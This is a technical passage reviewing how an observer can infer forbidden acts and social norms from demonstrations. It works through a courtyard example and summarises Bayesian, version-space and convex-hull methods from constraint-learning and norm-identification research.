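A minimum gain, a penalty per rule and a limit on false rules all produce a single list of accepted rules, which doesn't show how strong the evidence for each rule was. In the courtyard, a list of only the lawn and gate rules doesn't show that the lawn rule has much better evidence than the gate rule, or that 20 walks can't settle whether the fountain or the terrace is off limits.

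The observer could instead give every possible set of rules a probability and never choose one. The best argument for this is that choosing one set discards information that matters for action. Suppose a delivery robot finds its usual path blocked and can get through only by crossing the lawn or using the side gate. A list that bans both doesn't help it choose, but probabilities do, because the lawn is almost certainly off limits and the gate may well be permitted. It may also be worth avoiding a terrace that is probably permitted if the detour adds only one step.

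### The courtyard's posterior

The posterior of a rule set is its probability after the observer takes the demonstrations into account. If each rule has a prior probability π of being in force, independently of the others, then for a rule that nobody broke in N walks

posterior odds = π / (1 − π) × 1 / (1 − s)^N

where s is again the share of remaining behavior that the rule forbids, given the other rules in the set.

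With a prior of 0.1, each rule starts at odds of 1 to 9. If the lawn rule is in force, the 20 walks multiply the gate rule's odds by 21.8, which gives a posterior of about 0.71. If the lawn and gate rules are both in force, the walks multiply the fountain rule's odds by only 1.97, which gives a posterior of about 0.18. The terrace rule has the same posterior as the fountain rule because the evidence for them is identical.

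These figures assume that the observer knows which other rules are in force. Otherwise, the observer has to weigh every possible set of rules. M candidates give 2^M sets, because each rule is either in or out. The walkers broke 46 of the courtyard's 50 candidate rules, which leaves four candidates and 16 possible sets.

| Rules in force | Posterior |
|---|---|
| Lawn, gate | 0.479 |
| Lawn | 0.198 |
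| Lawn, gate, fountain (the correct set) | 0.105 |
| Lawn, gate, terrace | 0.105 |
| Lawn, fountain | 0.039 |
| Lawn, terrace | 0.039 |
| All four | 0.024 |
| Lawn, fountain, terrace | 0.008 |
| The eight sets without the lawn rule, together | 0.004 |

The most probable set has less than a 50% chance of being correct. Adding up the probabilities of the sets that contain each rule gives 0.996 for the lawn, 0.71 for the gate, and 0.18 each for the fountain and the terrace.

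An observer who commits to the lawn and gate rules has to start again if anyone uses the gate. Averaging over all 16 sets gives the next walker about a 4% chance of using the gate, so the observer can update the probabilities if that happens. The posterior also gives the expected share of false rules in any list, which is about 14% for the lawn and gate rules. ForwardStop, which uses no prior, estimated 2.4% for the same rules.

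With so few walks, the posterior depends heavily on the prior. If the lawn rule is in force, the gate rule's posterior is 0.31 with a prior of 0.02 and 0.96 with a prior of 0.5. An observer who reports a posterior of 0.71 should also report the prior.

### Sampling rule sets

The courtyard has few enough candidate rules to list every possible set, but 68 candidates give about 3 × 10^20 sets. If people sometimes break real rules, a violation no longer eliminates a candidate, so the list can't shrink as it did in the courtyard.

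Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) avoids listing every set by moving from one set to another at random. At each step, the algorithm picks a candidate rule and proposes adding it to the current set, or removing it if it is already there. If the new set is more probable, the algorithm moves to it. Otherwise, it moves with a probability equal to the new set's posterior divided by the current set's. From the set containing the lawn and gate rules, it would accept a proposal to add the terrace rule 22% of the time and a proposal to drop the gate rule 41% of the time. As the run gets longer, the share of time spent on each set approaches that set's posterior.

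*Bayesian Methods for Constraint Inference in Reinforcement Learning* (Papadimitriou, Anwar and Brown, 2022) introduced a method of this kind, Bayesian Inverse Constraint Reinforcement Learning (BICRL). It can learn from fragments of trajectories, from imperfect demonstrations and in environments with random outcomes. Papadimitriou and colleagues report more accurate constraints and safer behavior than with earlier methods. They also point out that a learner with a posterior can ask about whatever is most uncertain, which in the courtyard would be the gate.

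Liu and colleagues explain that BICRL has mainly been a method for small, discrete worlds because sampling sets of constraints in a continuous space takes too much computation. They describe a later alternative, variational inference, which fits a simpler distribution to the posterior instead of sampling from it.

*Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models* (Papadimitriou and Brown, 2024) extended the approach to soft rules with different penalties. A person sorts the demonstrations into groups from best to worst, and the algorithm looks for penalties that explain the ranking. Each feature of the environment has a penalty weight and a separate on-off variable for whether it is a constraint. At each step, the algorithm either flips one on-off variable or slightly changes one weight.

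The on-off variables were tested in a simulated navigation task with two forbidden regions, where the penalty for entering one was ten times the penalty for entering the other. From 60 demonstrations in each of three groups, the method correctly identified both constraints. A version without the on-off variables also penalized two features that should have had no penalty. A weight that can take any value will rarely be exactly zero, so that version tends to turn every feature into at least a weak rule.

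In another test, a simulated running robot was penalized for going beyond position 8. The method's mean squared error for the boundary's location was 0.073, compared with 69.74 for an earlier method, which tended to place the boundary near the robot's starting point. But Papadimitriou and Brown gave their own method 100 good and 100 bad demonstrations, while the earlier method got 200 good ones, some of which crossed the boundary. Labeled bad examples are much more informative than avoidance alone, so the comparison doesn't show how much the Bayesian calculation contributed to the lower error.

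### Learning norms by watching

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan used an approximation that needs less computation in their norm-learning experiment. Their simulated agents gather apples, which grow back more slowly as a nearby river gets dirtier. Three experienced agents (a cleaner, a farmer and an "egalitarian") follow the norms, and a newcomer watches them for 300 steps. The newcomer considers 31 possible prohibitions and 37 possible obligations, many of which differ only in their numbers. It gives each one a prior probability of 0.05 and accepts it once its posterior reaches 0.95.

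The newcomer keeps one probability for each norm, rather than one for each of the 2^68 possible sets of norms. This shortcut is called a mean-field approximation. After each step, the newcomer calculates, for each norm, how probable the other agents' actions would be if that norm were the only one in force, and uses the result to update the norm's probability.

Most of the real norms reached high probabilities within the 300 steps, whereas earlier trial-and-error methods had needed millions. But the newcomer also accepted many false norms. The table gives averages over 13 runs per condition. The last column is a rough estimate from the average precision and recall.

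| Norms in force | Precision after 75 steps | Recall after 75 steps | Precision after 300 steps | Recall after 300 steps | False norms accepted by the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.57 | 9 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.82 | 12 |
| 3 | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.83 | 11 |
| 4 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.83 | 12 |
| 5 | 0.47 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.83 | 9 |

The newcomer ended up with about ten false norms regardless of how many real norms there were. Precision was higher with five norms mainly because there were more real ones to find.

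Each accepted norm had a posterior of at least 0.95, so at most about 5% of them should have been false if the posteriors were accurate. With five norms in force, 68% were false. The newcomer was therefore much too confident, and a somewhat higher threshold would not have corrected that.

### Explaining away

Part of the overconfidence came from updating the probability of each norm as if it were the only one. When one explanation accounts for the evidence, other explanations of it should become less probable again, an effect statisticians call explaining away.

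Suppose the courtyard has only two candidate rules, "keep off the lawn" and "keep off the northern half of the lawn", each with a prior of 0.1. Under the base model, 30% of walkers would cross the lawn and 15% would cross its northern half. Nobody crosses the lawn in 20 walks.

An observer who considers the northern-half rule alone multiplies its odds by 1/0.85^20, or 25.8, and arrives at a posterior of 0.74. An observer who considers both rules together compares four sets. Relative to having no rules, their weights are

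- no rules: 1
- northern half only: 25.8/9 = 2.9
- whole lawn only: 1,253/9 = 139.2
- both rules: 1,253/81 = 15.5

The northern-half rule is in two of these sets, so its posterior is (2.9 + 15.5)/158.6, or about 0.12. This is close to its prior because the lawn rule already explains why nobody walks there.

More data makes the separate calculation worse. After 40 walks, the northern-half rule has a posterior of 0.99 when the observer considers it alone and 0.10 when the observer considers both rules. With an acceptance threshold of 0.95, the observer would add the rule to the list only under the separate calculation.

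The redundant rule is harmless here, since anyone who stays off the lawn also stays off its northern half. Some of the newcomer's false norms may have been harmless in the same way. The garden example is more serious. The orchard and pond are closed, but the gravel path to them is open. After 20 visitors, the false rule against taking the path has a posterior of 0.996 when the observer considers it alone. Considering all three rules together lowers it to 0.10, which is again its prior. This is correct and improves on greedy selection, which accepted the false rule first.

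Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan suggest calculating a probability for each norm separately, then combining them into probabilities for whole sets. This could restore explaining away, but it can't supply an explanation missing from the model. In the muddy corner example, an observer with a prior of 0.1 would give the false ban a posterior of 0.999 after 300 walks, because the base model leaves out the mud.

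The newcomer also missed a real obligation. Farmers were obliged to pay the cleaner in apples, but they had to chase the cleaner to do so and often failed. After 300 steps, the newcomer's average confidence in this norm was only 0.4. It often concluded that the obligation didn't exist, because its model of the other agents didn't distinguish between failing to fulfill a norm and not having one. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan note that many human obligations are also hard to fulfill, but people still regard them as binding.

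### Comparing each norm with no norms

In *A Bayesian Approach to Norm Identification*, Cranefield, Meneguzzi and colleagues (2016) also consider one norm at a time, but they keep only its odds relative to the hypothesis that there are no norms. Several candidate norms can hold at once, so their probabilities don't have to add up to 1, and using odds avoids listing every combination.

The method allows for violations. If 99% of decisions comply with the norms, a path that breaks a norm multiplies that norm's odds by 0.01 instead of eliminating it. With the courtyard's numbers, 20 people avoiding the lawn would multiply the lawn rule's odds by about 1,180. If one more person then crossed the lawn, the odds would still be about 12 times their starting value.

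Sanctions count as separate evidence. With the probabilities Cranefield and colleagues chose, a sanction right after a violation multiplies the norm's odds by about 98, and a violation that nobody sanctions divides them by about 50. If only 1% of decisions ignore the norms, the violation itself is strong evidence against the norm and almost cancels the evidence from the sanction, since 98 × 0.01 is about 1. If 30% of decisions ignore the norms, a sanctioned violation multiplies the odds by about 29. This fits their finding that sanctions affected the results more when violations were common.

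In the experiments, an agent traveled through a network of 35 points under seven norms, which the observer had to find among 1,932 candidates. The observer ranked the candidates by their odds and kept a fixed number of the highest-ranked ones. In a comparison with earlier methods, it kept 18 norms in nearly every case.

Cranefield and colleagues calculated precision and recall from the observer's routes. Their precision is the share of the observer's planned routes that comply with the real norms, so missed norms lower it. Their recall is the share of permitted routes that the observer is still willing to use, so false norms lower it. After 20 observations with 1% violations, precision averaged 65% and recall 96% over 50 repetitions. About a third of the observer's planned routes therefore still broke a real norm, while its false norms ruled out only about 4% of permitted routes.

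An earlier method based on data mining had a precision of 45% and a recall of 5%, and one based on recognizing agents' plans scored zero on both. The Bayesian method clearly did better, though Cranefield and colleagues acknowledge that the test used the kinds of norms their method can express, which may have disadvantaged the others.

*Identifying Norms from Observation Using MCMC Sampling* (Cranefield and Dhiman, 2021) removes the need for a fixed pool of norms by using a grammar that generates norms of any length. The prior probability that there is no norm is 0.5, and norms with longer conditions have lower priors. The sampler changes part of the current norm at random and accepts or rejects the result as before.

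The sampler was tested on a simulated robot arm that moved blocks into three zones. After putting a red block in zone 1, the robot had to put the next block in zone 2, although a square block could also go in zone 3. When the robot ignored this norm in less than a quarter of its runs, the sampler found the true norm or an equivalent one and gave it the highest posterior probability. When the robot ignored the norm more often, "no norm" sometimes had a higher posterior probability than the true norm.

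However, the ten chains in each trial had not settled into the same distribution. The standard measure of disagreement between chains should fall toward 1 as they get longer, but it rose from 1.05 to 1.24. A norm's frequency in the samples was therefore not a reliable estimate of its probability. Cranefield and Dhiman note that the chains can still be used to search for the single most probable norm. That is useful, but it loses the information about uncertainty that was the reason for calculating a posterior.

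### Acting on a posterior

The main objection to keeping probabilities is that an agent must eventually decide whether to use the gate. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan describe two ways to decide. With thresholding, the agent obeys every rule whose probability exceeds a cutoff. In the courtyard, a cutoff of 0.95 leaves only the lawn rule, and a cutoff of 0.5 adds the gate rule. No cutoff separates the fountain rule from the terrace rule.

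With sampling, the agent draws a set of rules from the posterior, obeys it for a while and then draws another. An agent in the courtyard would obey the lawn rule almost always, the gate rule 71% of the time, and the fountain and terrace rules 18% of the time each. Sampling has no fixed cutoff and helps the agent explore, but the agent will sometimes ignore a rule it believes is probably real.

Sampling also interferes with long tasks. In a second experiment by Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, new agents replaced old ones over several generations, and each agent drew a new set of norms every ten steps. Prohibitions passed between generations even when agents lived for only 50 steps, but obligations did not persist reliably even when agents lived for 600. An agent could start toward the river to clean it, draw a set without that obligation and give up halfway, which left the others with less evidence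 that the obligation existed. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan suggest this as one possible cause, along with agents having fewer chances to see others fulfill obligations.

Other Bayesian methods also end by choosing which rules to keep. Papadimitriou and Brown's algorithm returns the most probable constraints and penalties, and Cranefield and colleagues have to decide how many top-ranked norms to keep. Subramanian, Liu and colleagues (2024) observe in *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that practitioners want to know how confident they can be in a constraint before deciding to use it, which leaves the cutoff to the user.

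Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2025), in *Active inference and artificial reasoning*, set an explicit cutoff. Their simulated agent must learn how the colors of three balls determine the correct answer, and it can look at only one ball at a time. If the center ball is green, the answer is green. If it is red, the answer is the left ball's color, and if blue, the right ball's. The agent keeps a posterior over the possible rules and looks where it expects to learn the most about them. It commits to one rule only when that rule's log odds against all the others combined exceed a threshold, such as 16 nats, or about 9 million to 1. Friston and colleagues acknowledge that the agent could still commit too early, though rarely with a high threshold. In the courtyard, with a prior of 0.1 per rule, it would take about 537 walks for the correct set to reach 16 nats.

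An agent can also act without accepting any set of rules. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's formal model subtracts the expected penalty for breaking norms from the reward for each action. For a simple prohibition, the agent needs only the probability that the rule is in force and the penalty for breaking it. Obligations are harder because the agent has to plan a whole course of action without knowing which ones apply. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's simulations used thresholding and sampling instead.

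An agent that weighs expected outcomes still uses a cutoff, since it will avoid the terrace only if the rule is probable enough to justify the detour. But that cutoff depends on how bad a violation would be and how long the detour is, so the same posterior of 0.18 can justify avoiding the terrace on one walk and crossing it on another.

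## Accepting only what the demonstrations guarantee

An observer who relies on a posterior can still be badly overconfident, as Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's newcomer was. A more demanding observer accepts a conclusion only if it holds under every explanation that fits the demonstrations. If one of those explanations is correct, the conclusion must be true. This method needs no threshold, penalty or prior. Enlarging the candidate pool can't create false conclusions, though it may leave fewer that are certain. The observer also learns exactly what the demonstrations leave open, and so what to ask about or watch for next. A stopping criterion lacks these advantages because it accepts some risk of false rules to get a longer list.

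### Forbidden, allowed and unknown acts

A hypothesis here is one complete set of rules. The version space contains every hypothesis consistent with the demonstrations. An act is certainly forbidden if every hypothesis in the version space forbids it, certainly allowed if every one allows it, and unknown if they disagree.

In the courtyard, 16 rule sets are consistent with the 20 walks. The 46 acts that walkers performed are certainly allowed, but we can't be certain that any act is forbidden, even crossing the lawn, because one of the 16 sets, though very improbable, contains no rules.

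The observer must still decide how to treat the unknown acts. A permissive observer treats them as allowed, and so never accepts a false rule but may miss many real ones. A cautious observer treats them as forbidden, and so accepts every real rule in the pool, along with every false one that nobody happened to break. In the courtyard, the permissive observer accepts no rules, while the cautious one accepts all four, the same list that maximum likelihood gives.

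### Reasoning from cheaper routes

To conclude that an act is surely forbidden, the observer has to assume more about the demonstrators. Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, assume that each one takes the cheapest permitted route, or nearly so, and that the observer knows the cost, such as distance. Any cheaper route that was physically possible must then contain something forbidden, or the demonstrator would have taken it. Their method has three steps:

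1. Sample cheaper routes with the same start and goal as each demonstration. The sampler begins with one such route, changes it by a random amount in a random direction, keeps the result if it is still possible and cheaper, and repeats.
2. Divide the space into cells, and let each cell be 1 if forbidden and 0 if allowed. The cells on a demonstration must all be 0, and the cells on each cheaper route must add up to at least 1.
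3. Set each unvisited cell to 0 in turn and have a solver look for values of the other cells that meet all the conditions. If there are none, the cell is surely forbidden.

A long route that scores better than the demonstration reveals little, because any of its cells might be the forbidden one. The method therefore also samples better-scoring routes that differ from a demonstration in only a few cells. If only one cell differs, that cell must be forbidden.

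Chou and colleagues counted the consistent hypotheses on a five-by-five grid with a U-shaped forbidden area.

| Demonstrations | Consistent sets, using visited cells only | Consistent sets, using cheaper routes too |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33,554,432 | 33,554,432 |
| 1 | 262,144 | 11,648 |
| 2 | 4,096 | 48 |
| 3 | 1,024 | 12 |
| 4 | 256 | 3 |

After four demonstrations, eight cells remain unvisited. Six of them must be forbidden, and so must at least one of the other two. No task on this grid can show which, because no route better than the demonstrated one passes through only one of the two.

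Even unlimited demonstrations can't establish that the middle of a large forbidden area is forbidden. To conclude that one point on a shorter route is forbidden, the observer must know that every other point on that route is allowed, so the point must be one step away from allowed ground. Chou and colleagues prove that all points the demonstrations can show to be forbidden therefore lie within one step's length of the area's edge. Parts of the edge can stay unknown too. Along the long straight sides of another U-shaped obstacle, no shorter route had just one point inside, so the method could not mark those sides as forbidden.

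The guarantee also weakens when the observer checks a continuous path only at certain moments. A sampled route may cross the forbidden area between two checks, and the method then marks an allowed cell as forbidden. In a test with a simulated car, it marked some cells outside the obstacle. The theorem for this case guarantees only that marked cells lie no farther from the obstacle than the car could travel during a sampled run, and those runs lasted up to 14.1 seconds.

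### Assuming a shape for the rules

The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. *Learning Parametric Constraints in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2019) instead assumes that the forbidden area has a known form, such as a box with unknown sides. Any point between two forbidden points in a box is also forbidden, so the observer can now draw conclusions about the middle of the box. The method classifies each point as safe, unsafe or unsure. In one test, a simulated robot arm with seven joints had to keep its gripper within limits on position and tilt. After seven optimal demonstrations, the method was right about every point it classified as safe or unsafe.

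These guarantees depend on the form assumed for the forbidden area. Chou and colleagues prove that the guarantees hold if the observer allows at least as many boxes as the real area needs, and that they can fail with fewer. When the number is unknown, their method adds boxes until some arrangement fits the data. For a U-shaped obstacle that needed three boxes, the method used only two after the second demonstration and marked some permitted ground as surely forbidden. Fitting the third demonstration required another box, which corrected the mistake.

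The observer therefore still faces the problem of when to stop, but now with boxes instead of rules. The data can't determine the maximum number of boxes, since the demonstrations may never come near part of the forbidden area. The observer can choose a high limit, but will then be certain about less.

### Mixtures of safe behavior

Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, don't need to know what the demonstrators wanted, or to assume that they were good at getting it. Each constraint in their setting limits the expected total of some cost, such as time spent too close to other cars. They describe a policy, meaning an agent's complete way of choosing actions, by a list f of expected totals for known features. A policy is safe if, for every constraint j,

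φⱼ · f ≤ ξⱼ

where the weights φⱼ and the limit ξⱼ are unknown. Suppose two demonstrated policies, with totals f₁ and f₂, are both safe. An agent that follows the first with probability λ and otherwise follows the second has a cost of

λ(φⱼ · f₁) + (1 − λ)(φⱼ · f₂) ≤ λξⱼ + (1 − λ)ξⱼ = ξⱼ

so the mixture is safe too. The same argument covers any number of demonstrations. Every policy in their convex hull, the set of all possible mixtures, is therefore safe.

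No larger set has this guarantee. The faces of the hull are linear limits, so they could be the true constraints, in which case all the demonstrators obeyed the rules but any policy outside the hull would break one. Suppose one visitor to a park spends ten minutes at the pond and none in the orchard, and another spends six minutes in the orchard and none at the pond. Spending five minutes at the pond and three in the orchard is then guaranteed to be safe. Spending ten at the pond and six in the orchard is not, because there may be a limit on the combined time. Staying away from both is also outside the hull, and it might break a rule that requires a minimum.

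The hull shows only what is surely allowed. Lindner and colleagues add a surely forbidden region under stronger assumptions, including that each demonstrator is exactly optimal and that rewards are linear in the features. Suppose one driver settles at 60 km/h and another at 40. With a linear reward, the first driver must prefer going faster, so speeds above 60 must be forbidden, but this conclusion fails if that driver simply likes driving at 60.

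They tested the hull on ten-by-ten grids where an agent could visit ten of the cells only a limited amount. Over 100 repetitions, their method consistently returned safe policies, while the alternatives that inferred rewards did not. In a driving simulation, the method learned from cars turning left and right, and the resulting policy drove a car straight through the intersection safely. It needed about 200 demonstrations to earn high rewards. With a small hull, the search sometimes found no policy inside it, and the car fell back on stopping before the intersection, which was safe but earned no reward.

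If the demonstrators are exactly optimal, the hull eventually contains a best safe policy for new tasks of the same kind, but the worst-case bound on the number of demonstrations is discouragingly high. For a true safe set with 100 corners, the bound guarantees a less than 5% chance of falling short only after about 15,200 demonstrations.

### Whether there are enough demonstrations

Subramanian and colleagues let the user choose a confidence level instead of requiring certainty. Their method aims to return a constraint that is, with that level of confidence, at least as strict as the true one. The user also sets a target reward. If an agent obeying the inferred constraint can't reach the target, the user collects more demonstrations and tries again. The user therefore judges whether there are enough demonstrations to act both safely and usefully, rather than how many rules to accept.

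The method estimates the probability that people would judge a run to be safe and represents its uncertainty with a beta distribution. Earlier Bayesian methods used the distribution's average, but this one uses a lower value that the true probability exceeds with a chosen level of confidence. If four similar demonstrations support a run and nothing counts against it, the average is 0.83 and the value at 90% confidence is 0.63. With 19 similar demonstrations, the figures rise to 0.95 and 0.89, so more data loosens the constraint. In practice, a neural network estimates these counts by comparing the run with each demonstration.

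The researchers repeated each experiment 50 times. At 70% confidence, fewer than 30% of runs had a violation in four of five simulated robot tasks. The exception was a pendulum task where the reward encourages the agent to move toward the forbidden side. In a walking task at 80% confidence, the violation rate was below 20% with 100, 200 or 300 demonstrations, and rewards rose with the number of demonstrations.

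These results are encouraging, but they don't test the confidence level directly, because a constraint that is slightly too loose could lead to violations in every run or in none. A direct test would count how many of the 50 learned constraints were at least as strict as the true one. Subramanian and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't guarantee zero violations and that it assumes a known reward and infallible experts.

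### Better-than-expert runs as evidence

In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues extended the argument about higher-reward routes to robots whose equations of motion are unknown. Their method learns how the robot moves from safe demonstrations, then simulates random changes to the expert's actions over 24 steps. It keeps the altered runs that appear to have a higher total reward than the expert's, including the estimated value of the state where each run ends.

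Such a run must break a rule. If it broke none, following it with the best permitted continuation would give a permitted run that beats the expert's, which contradicts the assumption that the expert's run is the best one permitted. This proof requires an optimal expert, an exact model of the robot and exact values for the end points. The method has to estimate the model and the values, so it loses the guarantee. Still, when the researchers checked the selected runs, at least 92% in each of five robot tasks broke a true constraint.

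A neural network then learns a constraint from these runs and from mathematical conditions that an optimal permitted run should satisfy. Across four mazes, the overlap between the learned and true forbidden areas averaged 0.707, compared with 0.425 for an earlier method that also received potentially unsafe data. The researchers scored every method by marking the top 15% of positions as forbidden, so the comparison tests how well each method locates the forbidden area, but not how well it determines the area's size.

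On the five robot tasks, violations were 34.6% to 96.8% lower than with the earlier method, though the robots still broke the constraint in about 3 to 74 of every 1,000 steps.

The researchers also tried each source of evidence separately. With only the better-than-expert runs, the network forbade every move in a mixed set of safe and unsafe behavior in all five tasks, which resembles the cautious treatment of unknown acts. With only the optimality conditions, it permitted more moves than the true constraint did in four of the five tasks, which resembles the permissive treatment. With both sources, it permitted a share of moves much closer to the true share, but still below it in every task, by a little in some and a lot in others.

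### The cautious observer in the courtyard

Suppose the courtyard's walkers always take the shortest permitted route. Some of the 20 went the long way around the lawn, and others passed up a shortcut through the side gate. If neither shortcut required any other act that might be forbidden, crossing the lawn and using the gate must both be forbidden. Touching the fountain never shortens a walk, and crossing the terrace would not have shortened any of these 20, so we can't tell whether either act is forbidden.

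| Assumption about the walkers | Surely forbidden | Rules the permissive observer accepts | Rules the cautious observer accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| They tend to prefer better routes | None | None | All four |
| They always take the shortest permitted route | Lawn, gate | Lawn, gate | All four |

Under either assumption, the cautious observer forbids the terrace as well as the fountain, and the permissive observer misses the fountain rule. Under the base model, there is a 95% chance that someone will step on the terrace within 86 walks, which would leave the cautious observer with exactly the three real rules. More walks will never lead the permissive observer to accept the fountain rule, because no shortcut depends on touching the fountain.

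### When the assumptions fail

If a walker takes a 60-meter route around the lawn to look at the roses, the observer will wrongly conclude that something on the 52-meter direct route is forbidden. Chou and colleagues account for such detours by assuming a limit on how inefficient demonstrators can be. If a route may be up to 20% longer than necessary, only alternatives shorter than 50 meters count as evidence of a prohibition, so the 52-meter route doesn't count. In an experiment with human drivers in a simulator, they treated routes at least 10% more efficient than the driver's as certainly forbidden and gave routes with a smaller advantage a lower probability of being forbidden. This experiment had the highest error of any they ran.

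An incomplete cost function does more damage here than to a method based on probabilities. If the observer doesn't know about the mud, a single detour around the muddy corner makes the false ban look certain. The convex hull avoids this problem because it doesn't use a cost function, but it depends on a complete list of features. Suppose a gate is open only by day, and the features record how often people use the gate but not when. A policy that uses the gate at night can then look like a mixture of safe behavior.

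All these guarantees also hold only if no demonstrator breaks a rule. A single violation puts a forbidden act in the surely allowed category, and the longer the observer watches, the more likely they are to see one. If 1% of walkers cross the lawn despite the rule, the chance of seeing at least one do so is 18% in 20 walks and 95% in 300. The cautious observer who waits 86 walks for someone to show that the terrace is allowed has a 58% chance of wrongly concluding that the lawn is allowed too.

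## Does avoiding an act show that it is forbidden?

Every stopping criterion relies on the base model. If the model overestimates how much people want to do something, the observer can mistake their avoidance for obedience and accept a false rule even though the criterion works as intended.

Avoidance is the strongest evidence that an act is forbidden when the act would have been rewarding, as with the lion on the quicker bridge. But to judge this, the observer has to know what the demonstrator found rewarding. In their October 2026 paper, Zhang and colleagues still assume the reward is known in their main setting and treat an unknown reward only in an appendix.

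### The unpopular gate

The courtyard's base model predicts that 10% of walkers would use the side gate. Suppose that people dislike the gate because it sticks, and only 1% would use it even if it were open to everyone. Using the gate then makes up 1.4% of the behavior that the lawn rule still allows, instead of 14.3%. Twenty walks in which nobody uses the gate give the gate rule a total gain of 0.29 nats instead of 3.08, and the chance of seeing twenty such walks without a gate rule is 75% instead of 4.6%. With a prior of 0.1, the gate rule's posterior is 0.13 instead of 0.71, so the walks provide almost no evidence for the rule.

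An observer who doesn't know about the dislike will keep using the 10% figure. If the gate is open, a threshold of 0.1 on the gain per walk accepts the false ban whenever nobody uses the gate in 20 walks, which has a 75% chance of happening. The naming penalty of ln 50 accepts the ban after 26 walks in a row without gate use (a 69% chance), and even the Bonferroni correction at 5% accepts it after 45 (a 52% chance). The threshold kept out the false ban on cutting across the muddy corner because the model's error there was small, but here the error is larger than the threshold.

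### Individual and shared dislikes

An observer who suspects that people avoid an act because they dislike it can include that possibility in the calculation. The result then depends on whether people differ in what they dislike. The table gives the posterior probability of the gate rule under four beliefs, with a prior of 0.1. The lawn rule is in force, a different person takes each walk, and nobody uses the gate.

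| What the observer believes | After 20 walks | After 100 walks |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody dislikes the gate | 0.71 | Above 0.999 |
| Each walker separately has an even chance of disliking it | 0.36 | 0.997 |
| There is an even chance that everyone dislikes it | 0.22 | 0.48 |
| Everyone dislikes it | 0.13 | 0.32 |

If dislikes vary from person to person, about half of the 100 walkers won't mind the gate, and some of them would use it if they could. A shared cause, such as a sticking latch, affects all 100, so their avoidance is much weaker evidence of a rule. An observer who gave even odds that the latch was so bad nobody would use the gate could never raise the rule's posterior probability above 0.18, however many people walked by.

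MOCI allows for agents with different preferences, but it still marked some ordinary, unvisited tiles as forbidden. Shah and colleagues explain that the agents' goals gave them no reason to go there. They also warn that a low threshold can cause MOCI to mark a tile as forbidden when the agents merely disliked it.

An experiment tested whether modeling the preferences separately helps. It compared two versions of MOCI, one assuming a single type of preference and the other assuming two, on 50 random datasets that mixed the two kinds of agent. The table gives averages, with standard deviations in parentheses.

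| Measure | One preference type | Two preference types |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.857 (0.176) | 0.869 (0.157) |
| Recall | 0.935 (0.141) | 0.955 (0.109) |
| False positive rate | 0.0219 (0.0270) | 0.0206 (0.0257) |
| Log-likelihood per trajectory | −203.732 (0.146) | −203.699 (0.156) |

These differences show very little about constraints. Precision rose by 0.012 and recall differed by 0.020, but if the two sets of results were independent, the standard errors of those differences would be about 0.033 and 0.025. Both versions used the same datasets, so a paired comparison could be more precise, but Shah and colleagues don't report one. They claim statistical significance only for the likelihood.

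The improvement in likelihood is small too. If each dataset had 20 trajectories, as in the main experiment, the total gain was about 0.66 nats. A second preference type adds at least four adjustable numbers, for which the Akaike information criterion would subtract at least 4 nats. The test also doesn't cover dislikes that the model can't represent, because MOCI learned preferences over the same four terrain types that had generated the behavior.

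### Why simplicity doesn't separate rules from preferences

Learning people's preferences from the same behavior still requires assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a reward function and a planner that turns the reward into behavior, including through biases and mistakes. They prove that for any behavior and any reward function, some planner would produce that behavior from that reward function. A walker who never uses the gate may be obeying a rule, disliking the gate or failing to notice it. More observation can't settle which explanation is right in general, because the proof holds even for an observer who knows what the person would do in every situation.

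Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help either. One explanation is that the person wants nothing and has a planner that always produces the observed behavior. Another is that the person is rewarded for doing exactly what they do. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that in any reasonable description language, both are about as short as an explanation can be. Reversing a sensible explanation, so that the person wants the opposite and reliably fails to get it, adds little length. A hard rule works like an enormous negative reward for breaking it, so favoring short explanations can't reliably separate rules from preferences.

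They conclude that the observer needs assumptions about people that can't come from observation alone. The usual assumption is that people mostly choose what serves their goals. This rules out the stranger explanations, but not an ordinary dislike of a sticking gate.

### Keeping a distance from what is forbidden

Even when people avoid something because of a real rule, they may avoid more than the rule forbids. A driver who must not hit a wall also avoids approaching it too fast to brake. A backward reachable tube is the set of states from which an agent can no longer avoid failure. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) shows, in theory and in experiments, that constraint learning recovers this larger set rather than the failures themselves. The larger set is a useful safety limit for the same car, but a car with better brakes could safely enter some of those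 states, so the learned rule would be too strict for it.

### How people separate norms from desires

Someone who sees a diner cross an unfamiliar cafeteria to return a tray may not know whether the diner likes returning trays or everyone is expected to do it. Tan and Ong (2019), in *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, studied such judgments by asking 200 people in the United States about a diner who leaves a tray behind and a pedestrian who drops paper on the street. In each scene, a bystander sees this and either objects or says nothing.

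One group of participants estimated in advance how likely the norm and the desires were, and how each would affect what people did. A second group judged how likely the norm and the desires were after seeing the actions. Tan and Ong put the first group's estimates into several Bayesian models and measured how strongly the results correlated with the second group's judgments.

| Model | Returning trays | Littering |
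|---|---|---|
| Norms affect desires, and both affect actions | 0.944 | 0.934 |
| Norms and desires affect actions separately | 0.974 | 0.887 |
| Norms affect actions only through desires | 0.981 | 0.828 |
| Desires only | 0.944 | 0.772 |
| Norms only | 0.384 | 0.461 |

Removing desires made the model much worse in both scenes. Removing norms made less difference, and in the tray scene the desire-only model did as well as one of the three full models. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that people consider desires when they infer norms, but the evidence that a model also needs norms comes mainly from the littering scene. Tan and Ong suggest that a prohibition's effect is easier to distinguish from the effect of desires because a prohibition tends to conflict with what people want.

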